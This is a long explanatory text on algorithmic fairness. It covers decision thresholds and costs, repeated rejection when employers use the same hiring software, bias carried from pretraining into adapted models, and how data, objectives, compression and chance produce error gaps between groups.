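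A false alarm can do harm even when the action it triggers is meant to help. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) discusses systems that predict which students will struggle. A student wrongly flagged as at risk takes an advising slot from someone who needs it and may face stigma. The opposite error is harder to notice, because an adviser may never notice a struggling student who was predicted to succeed. According to *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020), the harm of unnecessary support in the justice system depends on how welcome and how restrictive the support is.

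### Whose costs count?

The threshold depends on whose costs are included, which the rule doesn't specify. Suppose a lender earns 1,000 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 4,000 on a default. Counting only its own costs, it should refuse applicants whose risk of default is above 1,000/(1,000 + 4,000), or 20%. But if being wrongly refused costs an applicant another 3,000 dollars, including that loss raises the threshold to 50%, and an applicant with a 30% risk would be approved instead of refused.

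Suresh and Guttag give a similar example from policing, where police may care most about failing to identify dangerous people, while residents may care most about being wrongly labelled as dangerous. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors and patients often value outcomes differently, and that patients' views ultimately matter more. Using a 6% threshold for cancer surgery means accepting about 16 unnecessary operations to treat one cancer. A patient who especially fears a missed cancer might prefer a 1% threshold, which means accepting 99 unnecessary operations to treat one cancer.

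Different thresholds for different groups are not always a sign of bias. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) allows each group its own threshold if a treatment helps some groups more than others. In the ovarian cancer example, if treatment did half as much good in one group but just as much harm, that group's threshold would rise from 6% to 11%.

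### When the use or the population changes

A model can also do harm when someone uses it for a decision it was not built for. Suresh and Guttag give the example of tools that predict future crime but also help judges decide the length of a sentence. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a prison sentence that a judge had imposed after seeing the defendant's COMPAS scores. The court noted that COMPAS was intended for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole. It still let judges consider the scores at sentencing, but barred them from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

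An accurate prediction of rearrest could still be a poor reason for a longer sentence. In the Los Angeles model, a person's age at first arrest was among the most useful features. Knowing that age may help staff decide who needs support, but a judge who used it to lengthen a sentence would be punishing someone for more than the crime. Rodolfa and colleagues warn that the wrong agency could misuse their model. If police used its list to choose whom to watch, people with high scores would face surveillance instead of receiving support.

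A score may be wrong for a new population even if its use stays the same. The Framingham heart disease score was developed from data on residents of one Massachusetts town. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) cites an evaluation in which the score overestimated risk in both women and men, and did more harm than good at thresholds of about 20% and above.

Whether an overestimate of risk does harm can depend on the threshold for treatment. At a threshold of 20%, a false alarm is a quarter as bad as a miss. Suppose 100 patients score above 20%, but their true risk is 15%. Treating them helps 15 people and needlessly treats 85, for a net benefit of 15 − 85/4, or about −6, so treating nobody would be better. For a milder treatment with a threshold of 10%, a false alarm is only a ninth as bad as a miss, and treating the same patients has a net benefit of 15 − 85/9, or about +6. The overestimate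 would then do no harm to these patients as a group.

### Pictures and opportunities

Whether a dataset causes representational or allocative harm can also depend on its use. Suppose a collection of captioned photographs shows few women as scientists. An image generator trained on it may cause representational harm by showing scientists mostly as men, as the generators tested in *Newer Is Not Fairer* did. If a conference organiser trains a model on the same photographs to find speakers, and it ranks women lower, the harm is allocative because some women lose invitations.

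The threshold rule can help with the speaker search, because each candidate is a real person who either is or isn't suitable. But a generated picture of an imaginary scientist is neither a false alarm nor a miss. To judge the generator, we have to compare the share of women across many pictures with a standard that suits the use. A report on the labour market needs pictures that match women's actual share of a profession, while a careers website for children might reasonably show equal numbers of women and men.

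### Do models that share data fail the same people?

People also encounter more than one model. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies that consider the same ten excellent candidates and each wrongly reject two. If all three reject the same two, those two have no chance of a job at any of the companies, but if each rejects a different two, every candidate still has at least two chances. Each company's false negative rate is 20% in both cases.

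In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether sharing training data makes such repeated failures more common. They used US census data to train one model to predict whether a person was employed, another to predict the person's income relative to the poverty line, and a third to predict whether the person had health insurance. In the shared design, all three models learned from data on the same people. In the separate design, each model learned from a different random sample of the same size. With samples of 1,000 people, the shared design used data on 1,000 people in total and the separate design used data on 3,000.

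For each design, the researchers divided the share of people for whom all three models were wrong by the share expected if the models' errors were independent. For example, if each model is wrong for 20% of people and the errors are independent, all three should be wrong for 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of people. If all three are actually wrong for 2.4%, the ratio is 3.

Sharing data generally raised this ratio. The same pattern appeared with four types of model and with two other datasets, on German loans and US law students. A likely reason is that if a sample includes few people of a certain kind, every model trained on it has little data about them. But with logistic regression on the census data, the separate design sometimes had a similar or higher ratio. On the census data, the difference between the designs was clearest with small training sets and shrank as the sets grew.

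Ordinary tests would not detect this effect because the models' error rates were nearly identical in the two designs. Comparing racial groups would also miss most of it. Suppose two models are each wrong about half the people in every group. If they are wrong about the same half, the ratio for individuals is 2, but every group has the same error rate. In the census experiments, the ratio was consistently higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it was close to 1.

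In these experiments, every wrong prediction counted as a failure, whether or not it would hurt anyone. A person wrongly predicted to have health insurance could miss an offer of help, or the error could have no effect. The results show that the same people can be subject to repeated errors, but not how much harm this does.

### Repeated rejection in practice

Toups and colleagues found that commercial systems also tend to fail on the same cases. They compared three systems on each of eleven datasets of images, speech or text. On one set of photographs, the systems misidentified the emotion on a face 28%, 34% and 39% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 4% of the photographs, but all three were wrong on about 15%. When one system improved, only about 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both of the others got wrong. The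 study doesn't show whether shared training data caused the overlap, and some cases may be harder for current systems.

The best evidence on hiring comes from Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position decided whether to recommend them. Employers were unlikely to consider applicants the model did not recommend. The models shared some training data, because each learned to distinguish an employer's current staff from random people in pymetrics's database. The models also used many of the same games, and applicants' results were reused for up to 330 days.

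The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. At that rate, if decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected for all four, but 10% were. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied by position, but the researchers still found more repeated rejection than expected by chance after accounting for that variation. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten.

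In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies, and repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. The comparison suggests that repeated rejection increases when employers use the same software company, but the researchers designed the fictional applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, which could also lead several employers to reject the same person. The pymetrics data included no independent measure of ability, so they cannot show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

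In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question whether a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one whether employers use one algorithm or ninety, though the algorithm may change which ten. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the argument fails if every employer hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, because the number of jobs then depends on the scores. Many uses of prediction are more like hiring by a fixed threshold. A bank can approve every applicant it considers safe, and a speech recognition system that works for one person takes nothing away from another. In these cases, models that fail the same people can leave more people with no alternative.

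## Does bias in pretraining data reach every model built on it?

Many developers who work with text or images start with a model that someone else has pretrained on a very large general dataset, such as text from the web, and adapt it to their own task. A hospital, an employer and a school could all build on the same pretrained model, so a bias in its training data might affect all three.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, call this possibility the bias transfer hypothesis. It holds that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over to the tasks people adapt it for, and do harm there. The hypothesis is partly right. Biases from pretraining often persist, but adaptation can also weaken or even reverse them. There are three common ways to adapt a model:

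| Method | What changes | Likely effect on a bias from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) | All the model's parameters | Can fade, or give way to a bias in the new examples |
| A small classifier on top | Only a new final layer, which uses the pretrained model's internal representation of each input | Often persists, because the representations stay the same |
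| Prompting | Only the instructions and examples in the input | Stays in the parameters, but the prompt can change how much it affects the answer |

Developers of language models usually do some further training themselves before release. A "base" model has only been pretrained, while an "instruction-tuned" model has also learned from examples of good answers, and often from ratings of its own answers.

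### Why a bias can survive further training

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) use a simple linear model to explain why bias persists. Suppose a model tells dogs from cats by adding up weighted features. Its pretraining photographs showed people with dogs but never with cats, so it learned a weight of 2 for "a person is visible". If a photograph otherwise looks equally like a dog and a cat, a visible person raises the predicted chance of a dog from 50% to 88%.

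When a developer trains the model further, each new example $i$ changes the weight of feature $j$ by

$$\Delta w_j = -\eta\,(\hat{p}_i - y_i)\,x_{ij}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted probability, $y_i$ is the label and $x_{ij}$ is the value of the feature. If none of the new photographs includes a person, $x_{ij}$ is always zero and the weight stays at 2, however many photographs the developer adds. Photographs of cats with people would lower the weight.

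Salman and colleagues found the same effect in neural networks. They pretrained one on photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did, then adapted it using photographs without people. The adapted model was still more likely to predict a dog when a person was visible, even after full fine-tuning.

In another experiment, the researchers added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet. Models adapted from a network trained on these images made more mistakes when a test image contained the square, even though none of their new training images did. The effect was weaker with full fine-tuning than with a small classifier. When the researchers also added the square at random to the new training images, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but a small classifier did not remove it completely.

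In a third experiment, 80% of the old faces in the pretraining data were men's and 80% of the young faces were women's. The researchers adapted the model using equal numbers of old and young women, and it still tended to classify men as old. Adding equal numbers of old and young men to the new data did not fully correct a small classifier. The main text describes this dataset as half men, but according to the appendix, the plotted results come from one with 20% men, so the experiment may understate how much balanced data can help.

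### Tests on older language models

Steed and colleagues tested the hypothesis by fully fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, for two tasks. The first was to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The second was to recognise toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages.

Researchers weakened a pretrained model's stereotypes or replaced all its parameters with random numbers before fine-tuning it, but neither change had much effect on the final gaps between groups. Pretraining raised the model's accuracy at identifying occupations from biographies from 80% to 86%, but the gaps for each occupation were nearly the same with and without it (a correlation of 0.93). Even after they applied a method for removing gender associations, the model correctly identified surgeons 1.3 times as often when their biographies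 had originally used "he" as when they had used "she".

The fine-tuning data explained much more than the pretrained model did. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10 percentage points higher, the ratio of the correct prediction rate for women to the rate for men was about 6.5% higher. Greatly reducing the pretrained model's association between pronouns and an occupation changed that ratio by only about 0.5%.

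Pretraining still mattered when the fine-tuning data lacked relevant examples. Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned certain identity terms, such as "gay", from the toxicity data. A model without pretraining lost its original pattern of bias, but the pretrained model kept it (a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern) and classified the single word "gay" as toxic. This fits Salman and colleagues' explanation, because the remaining data contained nothing that could correct the association.

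The biographies contain many of the same gender stereotypes as the pretraining text, so fine-tuning on them can reintroduce a bias after someone has removed it. Cleaning only one of the two datasets may therefore achieve little.

### Does bias inside a model predict bias in use?

Researchers can measure bias inside a model, for example by how strongly it associates "engineer" with men, or they can measure error gaps on a task. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of measure across hundreds of models built on word embeddings. The tasks were detecting hate speech in English and Spanish, and working out which person a pronoun refers to in English. The researchers made the embeddings more or less biased and recorded how the results changed.

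The internal score had no consistent relationship with bias across the tasks and types of embedding. With one type, it had a moderate positive correlation with bias on the pronoun task. In most other conditions, there was no correlation or a negative one.

The results depended partly on how bias was measured. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with an internal score based on words from the task tests. It found a moderate to high correlation for pronouns but still little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined another study that had found strong correlations, and the correlations disappeared when the internal measure used a different dataset from the task ($r^2$ = 0.025).

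An internal score can therefore be informative if it measures the association that matters for the task, but a good score does not guarantee fair results. In the 2024 study, an embedding with an internal score of zero could still have a gap of about 0.1 on the pronoun task, where performance ranges from 0 to 1.

### Stereotypes in newer language models

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied more than 780 saved versions of language models, mostly from families whose developers publish their training data. They used pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy", and counted how often a model gave the stereotyped version a higher probability. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, this preference grew mostly in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterward, even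 during instruction tuning. The preference tended to be stronger for stereotypes whose words appeared together more often in the pretraining text.

Prompting does not erase such patterns either. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral on 3,160 sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model linked it to "he" than to "she". They measured this gap once with the model's plain next-word predictions and once with multiple-choice prompts. Across occupations, the two sets of gaps correlated at 0.94 or higher. For Mistral and Falcon, the gaps in the base and instruction-tuned versions correlated at 0.98 or higher.

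A high correlation means the pattern of bias stays the same, but its size can still change. If a prompt halved the gap for every occupation, the correlation would be 1. In the larger Llama 3 model, prompting reduced the average gap from 22% to 10%. Both measurements used the same sentences, which *Choose Your Lenses* suggests makes a high correlation more likely.

Some prompts also changed the pattern. When a prompt for the smaller Llama 3 model began with reversed stereotypes, such as saying that all or most drummers are women, the correlation became negative (−0.62). With the same method, Falcon's correlation was still 0.87.

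The best way to separate the effects of pretraining and later training is to swap the later training data between models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this with two pretrained models in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* and found that patterns of bias depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data. However, they studied cognitive biases (systematic errors in judgement), not bias against groups.

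*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared the expertise of models' answers to prompts mentioning different demographic groups. Instruction tuning generally made the answers more expert but left the groups' ranking mostly unchanged. Similarly, in the OLMo 3 stories described earlier, later training produced more female characters but occupational stereotypes persisted.

### How later training changes hiring decisions

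In hiring tests, newer models have often shown a different direction of bias from older ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on matched job applications. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, favoured White applicants over Black applicants, and men over women by 1.92 percentage points. Models from 2024 onwards either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants by 0.37 to 3.01 points. They also either had no gender gap or favoured women.

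*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) compared 20 instruction-tuned models with 9 base models. The tuned models' preference ratios, converted from a logarithmic scale so that 1 means equal treatment, were about 1.13 for women compared with men, 1.08 for Black candidates compared with White ones and 0.94 for disabled candidates compared with others. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), later training shifted hiring scores slightly in favour of women (+0.011) and Black applicants (+0.015) but against applicants over 40 (−0.036).

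These results suggest that later training does not help every disadvantaged group. One possible reason is that developers pay more attention to race and gender than to age and disability when they choose training examples.

But later training may not have created all of these preferences. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, the base models gave almost no weight to candidates' qualifications. A model that cannot assess applications will give nearly random answers, which may look unbiased. Instruction tuning could therefore have taught the models new preferences, or made them better at the task and so revealed preferences they already had. Comparing base and tuned models does not show how much each explanation contributes.

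Results also depend on how obvious the test is. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models the same invented cases as human survey participants. In one survey, German participants used a five-point scale to rate how likely they would be to invite a prospective tenant to a viewing. They rated transgender applicants about 0.2 points lower than men who were not transgender. The base version of a large Llama 3.1 model had almost the same bias, but the instruction-tuned version rated transgender applicants 0.05 points higher.

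The tuned models still gave stereotyped answers in another test, which asks questions that cannot be answered from the information given. A score of 0 means no preference for the stereotyped answer. With instruction tuning, the large Llama model's score for gender identity fell from 2.6 to 1.4, but its score for age rose from 23.7 to 32.1. Weeber and colleagues suggest that explicit words such as "trans" trigger responses learned in later training. They could not confirm this because they did not know exactly how the developers had trained the models.

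They also write that base models were more biased than tuned ones on this test, but their overall scores support this only for the Qwen models. Mistral's score rose from 2.2 to 11.9 with tuning. As in the hiring tests, the base model's low score may be partly due to poor answers.

### Associations and decisions in models from 2026

A model's strong stereotypes do not always affect its decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, using Chilean surnames associated with high social status. In the first test, each model received only a person's surname and divided 100 points between possible backgrounds, such as more and less prestigious universities. The models gave high-status backgrounds 6 to 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones.

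The models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The applicants' records were identical except for their names. In five of the eight models, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than 0.1 standard deviations. These five included Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the largest gap in the first test, at 62 points. The largest effect in any model was 0.095 standard deviations.

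Across the eight models, the correlation between the two tests was only 0.20, though an estimate from so few models is very uncertain. The result supports Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' warning that internal associations are a poor guide to bias in use. It does not show that surnames never matter, because each record contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and models might rely more on a surname if they were given little else about the applicant.

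### One image model, several tasks

CLIP is a model pretrained to match images with captions, using 400 million pairs. Developers can use it to classify photographs, search for them or help write captions, often without further training. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier tests of CLIP and adds new ones.

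One of the earlier tests used CLIP to classify 10,000 computer-generated portraits. CLIP was more likely to label a portrait attractive if it also labelled it female, and more likely to label it rich if it also labelled it male. The same pretrained model can therefore favour women for one label and men for another.

Averages across tasks can hide bias. Suppose a search for "homemaker" returns nine women and one man, and a search for "technician" returns one woman and nine men. Together the results are half women, although both searches are heavily skewed. Ali and colleagues make this criticism of a study that reported an average of 6.4 men in the first ten images across many gender-neutral searches.

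They also argue that the right measure depends on the task. If people agree on a photograph's correct label, a model should find that label equally often in each group. If the label is a matter of opinion, the model should apply it at the same rate to each group. An image search may instead need to show equal numbers of people from each group, whatever their share of the collection. Since no model can meet all these standards at once, nobody can certify a pretrained model as fair for every use.

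### Why the source of a bias is hard to trace

Yahia and colleagues could compare models with their pretraining text because the developers of OLMo 2 and Pythia had published that text. Many companies do not disclose their training data. Outsiders can still measure the bias of a finished model, but they may not know whether the bias came from the original text, the company's filtering or later training.

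Filters can change who is represented in the training data. Suppose 5% of a collection is in a minority dialect, and a quality filter keeps 30% of the standard text but only 10% of the dialect text. The dialect's share falls to 1.7%. A filter that removes every page containing a certain insult could also remove pages where members of the insulted group discuss their experiences. The training data would contain fewer ordinary uses of the group's language, even if the filter also removed a lot of abuse.

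The effect of a filter on stereotypes is hard to predict. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the share of stereotyped choices on one test by 3.7 percentage points for one collection of web text, but lowered it by 1.85 points for another. Removing text from Reddit brought the gender results closer to an even split on two tests, but moved the race results in opposite directions.

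Some of these changes may be due to chance. The researchers also compared ten smaller models trained on the same data with different random starting points. The models' overall scores on the first test differed by up to 3.9 points, and their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.4. A developer who changed a filter and trained one new model could not tell whether a difference of two or three points came from the filter or from chance.

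## How much of the unfairness comes from the model, not the data?

In June 2020, a program called PULSE turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp picture of a White man. PULSE, built at Duke University, takes a low-resolution face and generates a detailed one that would match it if shrunk. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". As Synced (2020) reported, he added that the same program trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that dataset bias alone doesn't explain the harms.

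The Gradient, an online magazine, collected the exchange that followed. LeCun denied having said that data were the only cause, and listed five causes: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective it is trained on, and how people use it. But he argued that data are now the main source, because modern networks learn their own features from raw images. He also suggested showing the network equal numbers of examples from each category, and another researcher replied that this was an algorithmic choice too. Gebru left the discussion. Some critics thought LeCun had lectured an expert on her own subject, while others thought he was arguing in good faith.

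Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, argues that a model's design choices can amplify bias in its data rather than just reflect it. Correcting the data is expensive, and Hooker points out that it requires knowing in advance which sensitive features cause the problem and having complete labels for them and their proxies. Few medical records would meet those conditions for G6PD deficiency. Developers who change the model instead still need some group labels to check whether the change helped, but only for a test set, which is much smaller than a training set.

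### Changing one thing at a time

One way to settle such a dispute is to ask what would have changed the outcome. Developers can train the same model on other data, or another model on the same data. Here are invented error gaps between two groups, in percentage points:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed data | 10 | 4 |
| Balanced data | 2 | 2 |

With the small model and skewed data, the gap is 10 points. Balancing the data alone removes 8 points, and switching to the large model alone removes 6, which add up to more than the whole gap. When data and model interact like this, no single percentage of the gap is due to the data.

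PULSE's developers tried the first kind of change. They blamed racially unbalanced training data and retrained the system on a more diverse dataset, according to The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room*. Its accuracy with respect to race then ranged from 79% to 90%. This supports LeCun's diagnosis of the Obama picture, but a gap of 11 percentage points remained.

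Comparisons of finished products are harder to interpret. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes a test in which a researcher changed only the gendered words in 617 long-term care records and asked language models to summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described cognitive decline and fracture risk plainly for men, but softened the same facts into emotional sensitivity and anxiety for women. Meta's Llama 3 did not show the same gap. The article attributes the difference to one model's training choices, but the two companies also used different training data, so the test cannot separate the effects of the two.

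### An objective that favours common cases

Training usually lowers the average loss, so common cases have the most influence. Suppose 80% of the faces that could match a blurred picture have light skin, coded as 0, and 20% have dark skin, coded as 1. If a program must give one answer, scored by squared error, its best answer is 0.2. The error is then 0.04 for light-skinned people and 0.64 for dark-skinned people.

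With the same data, a program that minimises the larger of the two groups' errors would output 0.5, with an error of 0.25 for both groups. The average error would rise from 0.16 to 0.25. The objective therefore determines how the error caused by the imbalance in the data is split between the groups.

During the 2020 argument, the researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi suggested that a loss based on average error would make almost everyone look White, while one based on median error might make more people look Black. El Mhamdi was right that the loss matters, but in this example the median skin code is 0, so the loss based on median error would ignore the minority completely.

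### Amplifying a correlation

*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, 2023) uses "algorithmic bias" only when a model amplifies a bias in its training data. Amplification can occur simply because a model has to turn a probability into a yes-or-no answer.

Suppose lenders approved 60% of applicants from one district and 45% from another, and a model has to predict their decisions from the district alone. It is most accurate if it predicts approval for everyone in the first district and rejection for everyone in the second. Those predictions are right 60% of the time in the first district and 55% in the second, but they widen the gap in approval rates from 15 percentage points to 100. A model that copied the outcome of a random past applicant from the same district would keep the gap at 15 points, but it would be right only about half the time. When features are weak, making a model more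 accurate can therefore also make it amplify differences in the data.

Cooper and colleagues trained three types of model to predict lenders' decisions on 244,107 mortgage applications in New York in 2017. None used race as a feature. Their figures imply the actual approval rates in the first column:

| | Actual | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 78.7% | 84.8% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
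| Non-White applicants approved | 70.4% | 73.3% | 71.8% | 71.5% |
| Gap | 8.3 points | 11.5 points | 6.2 points | 7.9 points |

On the same data, logistic regression widened the gap, the decision tree narrowed it and the random forest nearly reproduced it. One possible reason is that a detailed decision tree gives each applicant the outcome of a few very similar past applicants, much like the copying rule above. The tree was also less accurate than logistic regression for both groups.

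*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which classifiers amplified bias mainly when they could recognise a person's group more easily than the label. For example, it may be easier to see that a photograph shows a woman than to see what she is doing. Amplification was also related to the model's size and overconfidence.

### Compression and privacy

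Developers often compress a model so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Pruning removes connections that seem unimportant, and quantization stores each number less precisely. Both can make the model less accurate on rare cases without much effect on its overall accuracy. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images show a rare case, and compression lowers accuracy on those from 80% to 50%. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points.

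The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an experiment on programs that recognise spoken keywords in English, French, German and Kinyarwanda. The performance gap between male and female speakers tended to be larger and more variable with lightweight models and with audio recorded at a lower sample rate. Which sex the program favoured depended strongly on the training dataset, so in this case the design mostly affected the size of the gap. But a lower sample rate also discards part of the sound, so it is as much a choice about data as about the model.

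Hooker also names training length and the use of differential privacy as choices that can reduce accuracy for under-represented groups. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a model, usually by capping the influence of each example and adding random noise.

Suppose each example can push the model by at most 1 unit, and the noise has a standard deviation of 50 units. If 1,000 examples share a pattern, their combined push is up to 1,000 units, and the noise is small by comparison. If only 20 examples share a pattern, their combined push is at most 20 units, and the model may not learn the pattern through the noise. More examples of the pattern or less noise would help, but reducing the noise weakens privacy.

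### Easy but misleading cues

A model can also rely on a misleading cue. For example, the chest X-ray models that Compton and colleagues tested seemed to predict a diagnosis from the hospital where the X-ray was taken. The data made this possible, but the images also contained signs of disease that a model could in principle have learned instead.

The rule a network learns may depend partly on chance. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which networks trained the same way, but from different random starting points, used different internal mechanisms and behaved differently on unfamiliar cases.

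### Gaps that depend on the training sample

Retraining the same type of model on a different random sample of the data can change the gap in error rates between groups. Cooper and colleagues split the COMPAS data, which cover 6,167 people, into training and test sets in 100 different ways. For each split, they drew 1,001 random resamples of the training set and fitted a logistic regression to each, 100,100 models in all. On average, the models misclassified 33.3% of non-White defendants and 33.2% of White defendants. Some models made errors at a higher rate for non-White defendants and others for White defendants, although large gaps were rarer than small ones.

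The researchers also trained 1,010 random forests, using ten splits of the data. One forest misclassified 40.5% of non-White defendants and 31.5% of White defendants. Another misclassified 35.2% of non-White defendants and 42.2% of White defendants. Both had an overall error rate of about 37.5%, so a developer who trained only one of them would have had no reason to suspect that its gap between the two groups was unusual.

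Not all of this difference came from the training sample, because the two forests also had different test sets. The three forests with the largest gaps against White defendants all came from the same split, out of ten. This suggests that the makeup of the test set also mattered.

For COMPAS, Cooper and colleagues' conclusion that error gaps nearly vanish depends on the unusual error rates described earlier, which divide the number of mistakes by the number of people in a group. The average forest wrongly flagged 18.0% of all non-White defendants and 16.0% of all White ones. Among people whom police did not rearrest, the usual basis for a false positive rate, the figures are about 35% and 26%.

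The gap still varied greatly by this usual measure. In the forest with the largest difference against non-White defendants by the researchers' own measure, the false positive rates were about 39% for non-White defendants and 17% for White defendants. In the forest with the largest difference in the other direction, they were about 34% and 35%. These figures are approximate because they assume that rearrest rates were the same in every split. They suggest that chance could make the COMPAS gap disappear or more than double it, but rarely produced a large gap against White defendants.

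The researchers' remedy was to make no prediction when the models disagreed, but this did not make the forests fair by the usual measure either. It left about 54% of defendants without a prediction. Among the rest, the combined model missed about 27% of the non-White defendants who were rearrested and 54% of the White ones, compared with 39% and 51% for the average forest. Combining models reduces the part of a gap that comes from chance, but much of this gap came from something else, such as the difference in rearrest rates between the two groups.

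### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Sometimes developers can choose between models that are about equally accurate. Cooper and colleagues also predicted which Californian workers earned more than 50,000 dollars, using census data on 195,665 people and no information about sex. The table gives averages over many training runs. The last four rows convert the published figures to the usual rates:

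| | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions, women | 21.5% | 21.0% |
| Wrong predictions, men | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Predicted high earners, women | 38.4% | 36.7% |
| Predicted high earners, men | 41.1% | 44.1% |
| High earners missed, women | 26% | 28% |
| High earners missed, men | 30% | 27% |
| Low earners wrongly flagged, women | 19% | 18% |
| Low earners wrongly flagged, men | 16% | 19% |

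The dataset is large and the results barely varied between splits, so these differences are probably not due to chance. With almost the same accuracy, the forest had a much larger gap in selection rates (7.4 points instead of 2.7) but smaller gaps in both kinds of error. About 35% of the women and 46% of the men were high earners, so the forest's gap in selection rates was also closer to the true gap of about 11 points.

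A developer therefore could not say that these data made either result unavoidable. But neither model is fairer by every measure, so someone has to decide which gap matters for the intended use. The choice of model made less difference for race, where the selection-rate gap between White and non-White workers was 9.2 percentage points with logistic regression and 8.4 with the forest.

In a related task, predicting who was employed, a decision tree's error rate was about one percentage point lower than logistic regression's for both women and men. The gap between the sexes in false positive rates also fell, from about 11 points to 8. Logistic regression probably misfit the data somewhat, since employment rises and then falls with age.

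Cooper and colleagues object that choosing among equally accurate models moves the arbitrariness from training to model selection. If a developer trains hundreds of models and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap, that small gap may be due to chance in the test set. Checking the model on a second test set that wasn't used to choose it would help detect this.

### Can anyone predict a model's bias from its data?

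Biderman and colleagues argue that developers still can't work out a model's behaviour before training it, though they could if data determined bias in a simple way. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as US labour statistics report. Matching those shares in the training images is not enough, and they say no current training method achieves the goal. By contrast, developers can forecast a large model's overall loss fairly well from its size and the amount of computing used to train it.

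One objection is that developers don't need a theory if they can correct the finished model. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly White men as chief executives, OpenAI added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. Biderman and colleagues reply that this leaves the underlying bias in place, and that fixes made after training often fail in new situations. But changing the prompts may be enough if the only aim is more varied pictures.

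Their argument is strongest for the exact size of a bias in a large model trained in several stages. Rough predictions are sometimes possible. Steed et al. and Yahia et al. both found that simple counts from the training data helped predict a model's biases, but neither result would let a developer calculate how large the next model's biases will be.

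## How can one tell which kind of data bias is present?

The cause of an error gap between groups is difficult to identify because different faults can produce the same gap. Suppose a model finds 85% of the recorded cases of a disease in group A but only 70% in group B. Group B may have too few training examples, or its records may contain weaker signs of the disease. Doctors may also have diagnosed some healthy people in group B by mistake, so the model could be right about some of the cases it seems to miss. The test records usually come from the same doctors as the training records, so they contain the same mistakes.

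In *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018) checked whether six common fairness measures could detect bias that the researchers had planted. Each of about 130,000 US citizens in the data had a score from 0 to 1 for how likely they were to sign up for a state agency's services, and a score above 0.5 counted as a true yes. To create label bias, the researchers lowered this cut-off to 0.3 for White people and raised it to 0.7 for Black people. To create sampling bias, they included White people with high scores more often than White people with low ones.

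When the true rates were equal in both groups, all six measures showed the least bias in the unaltered data. But in the original data, the true outcome was yes for 54% of White people and 12% of Black people. All six measures then showed substantial bias even when the researchers had added none, and most barely changed when the researchers added label bias. The measures could not distinguish a real difference in outcomes from a fault in the data.

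### Three ways groups can differ

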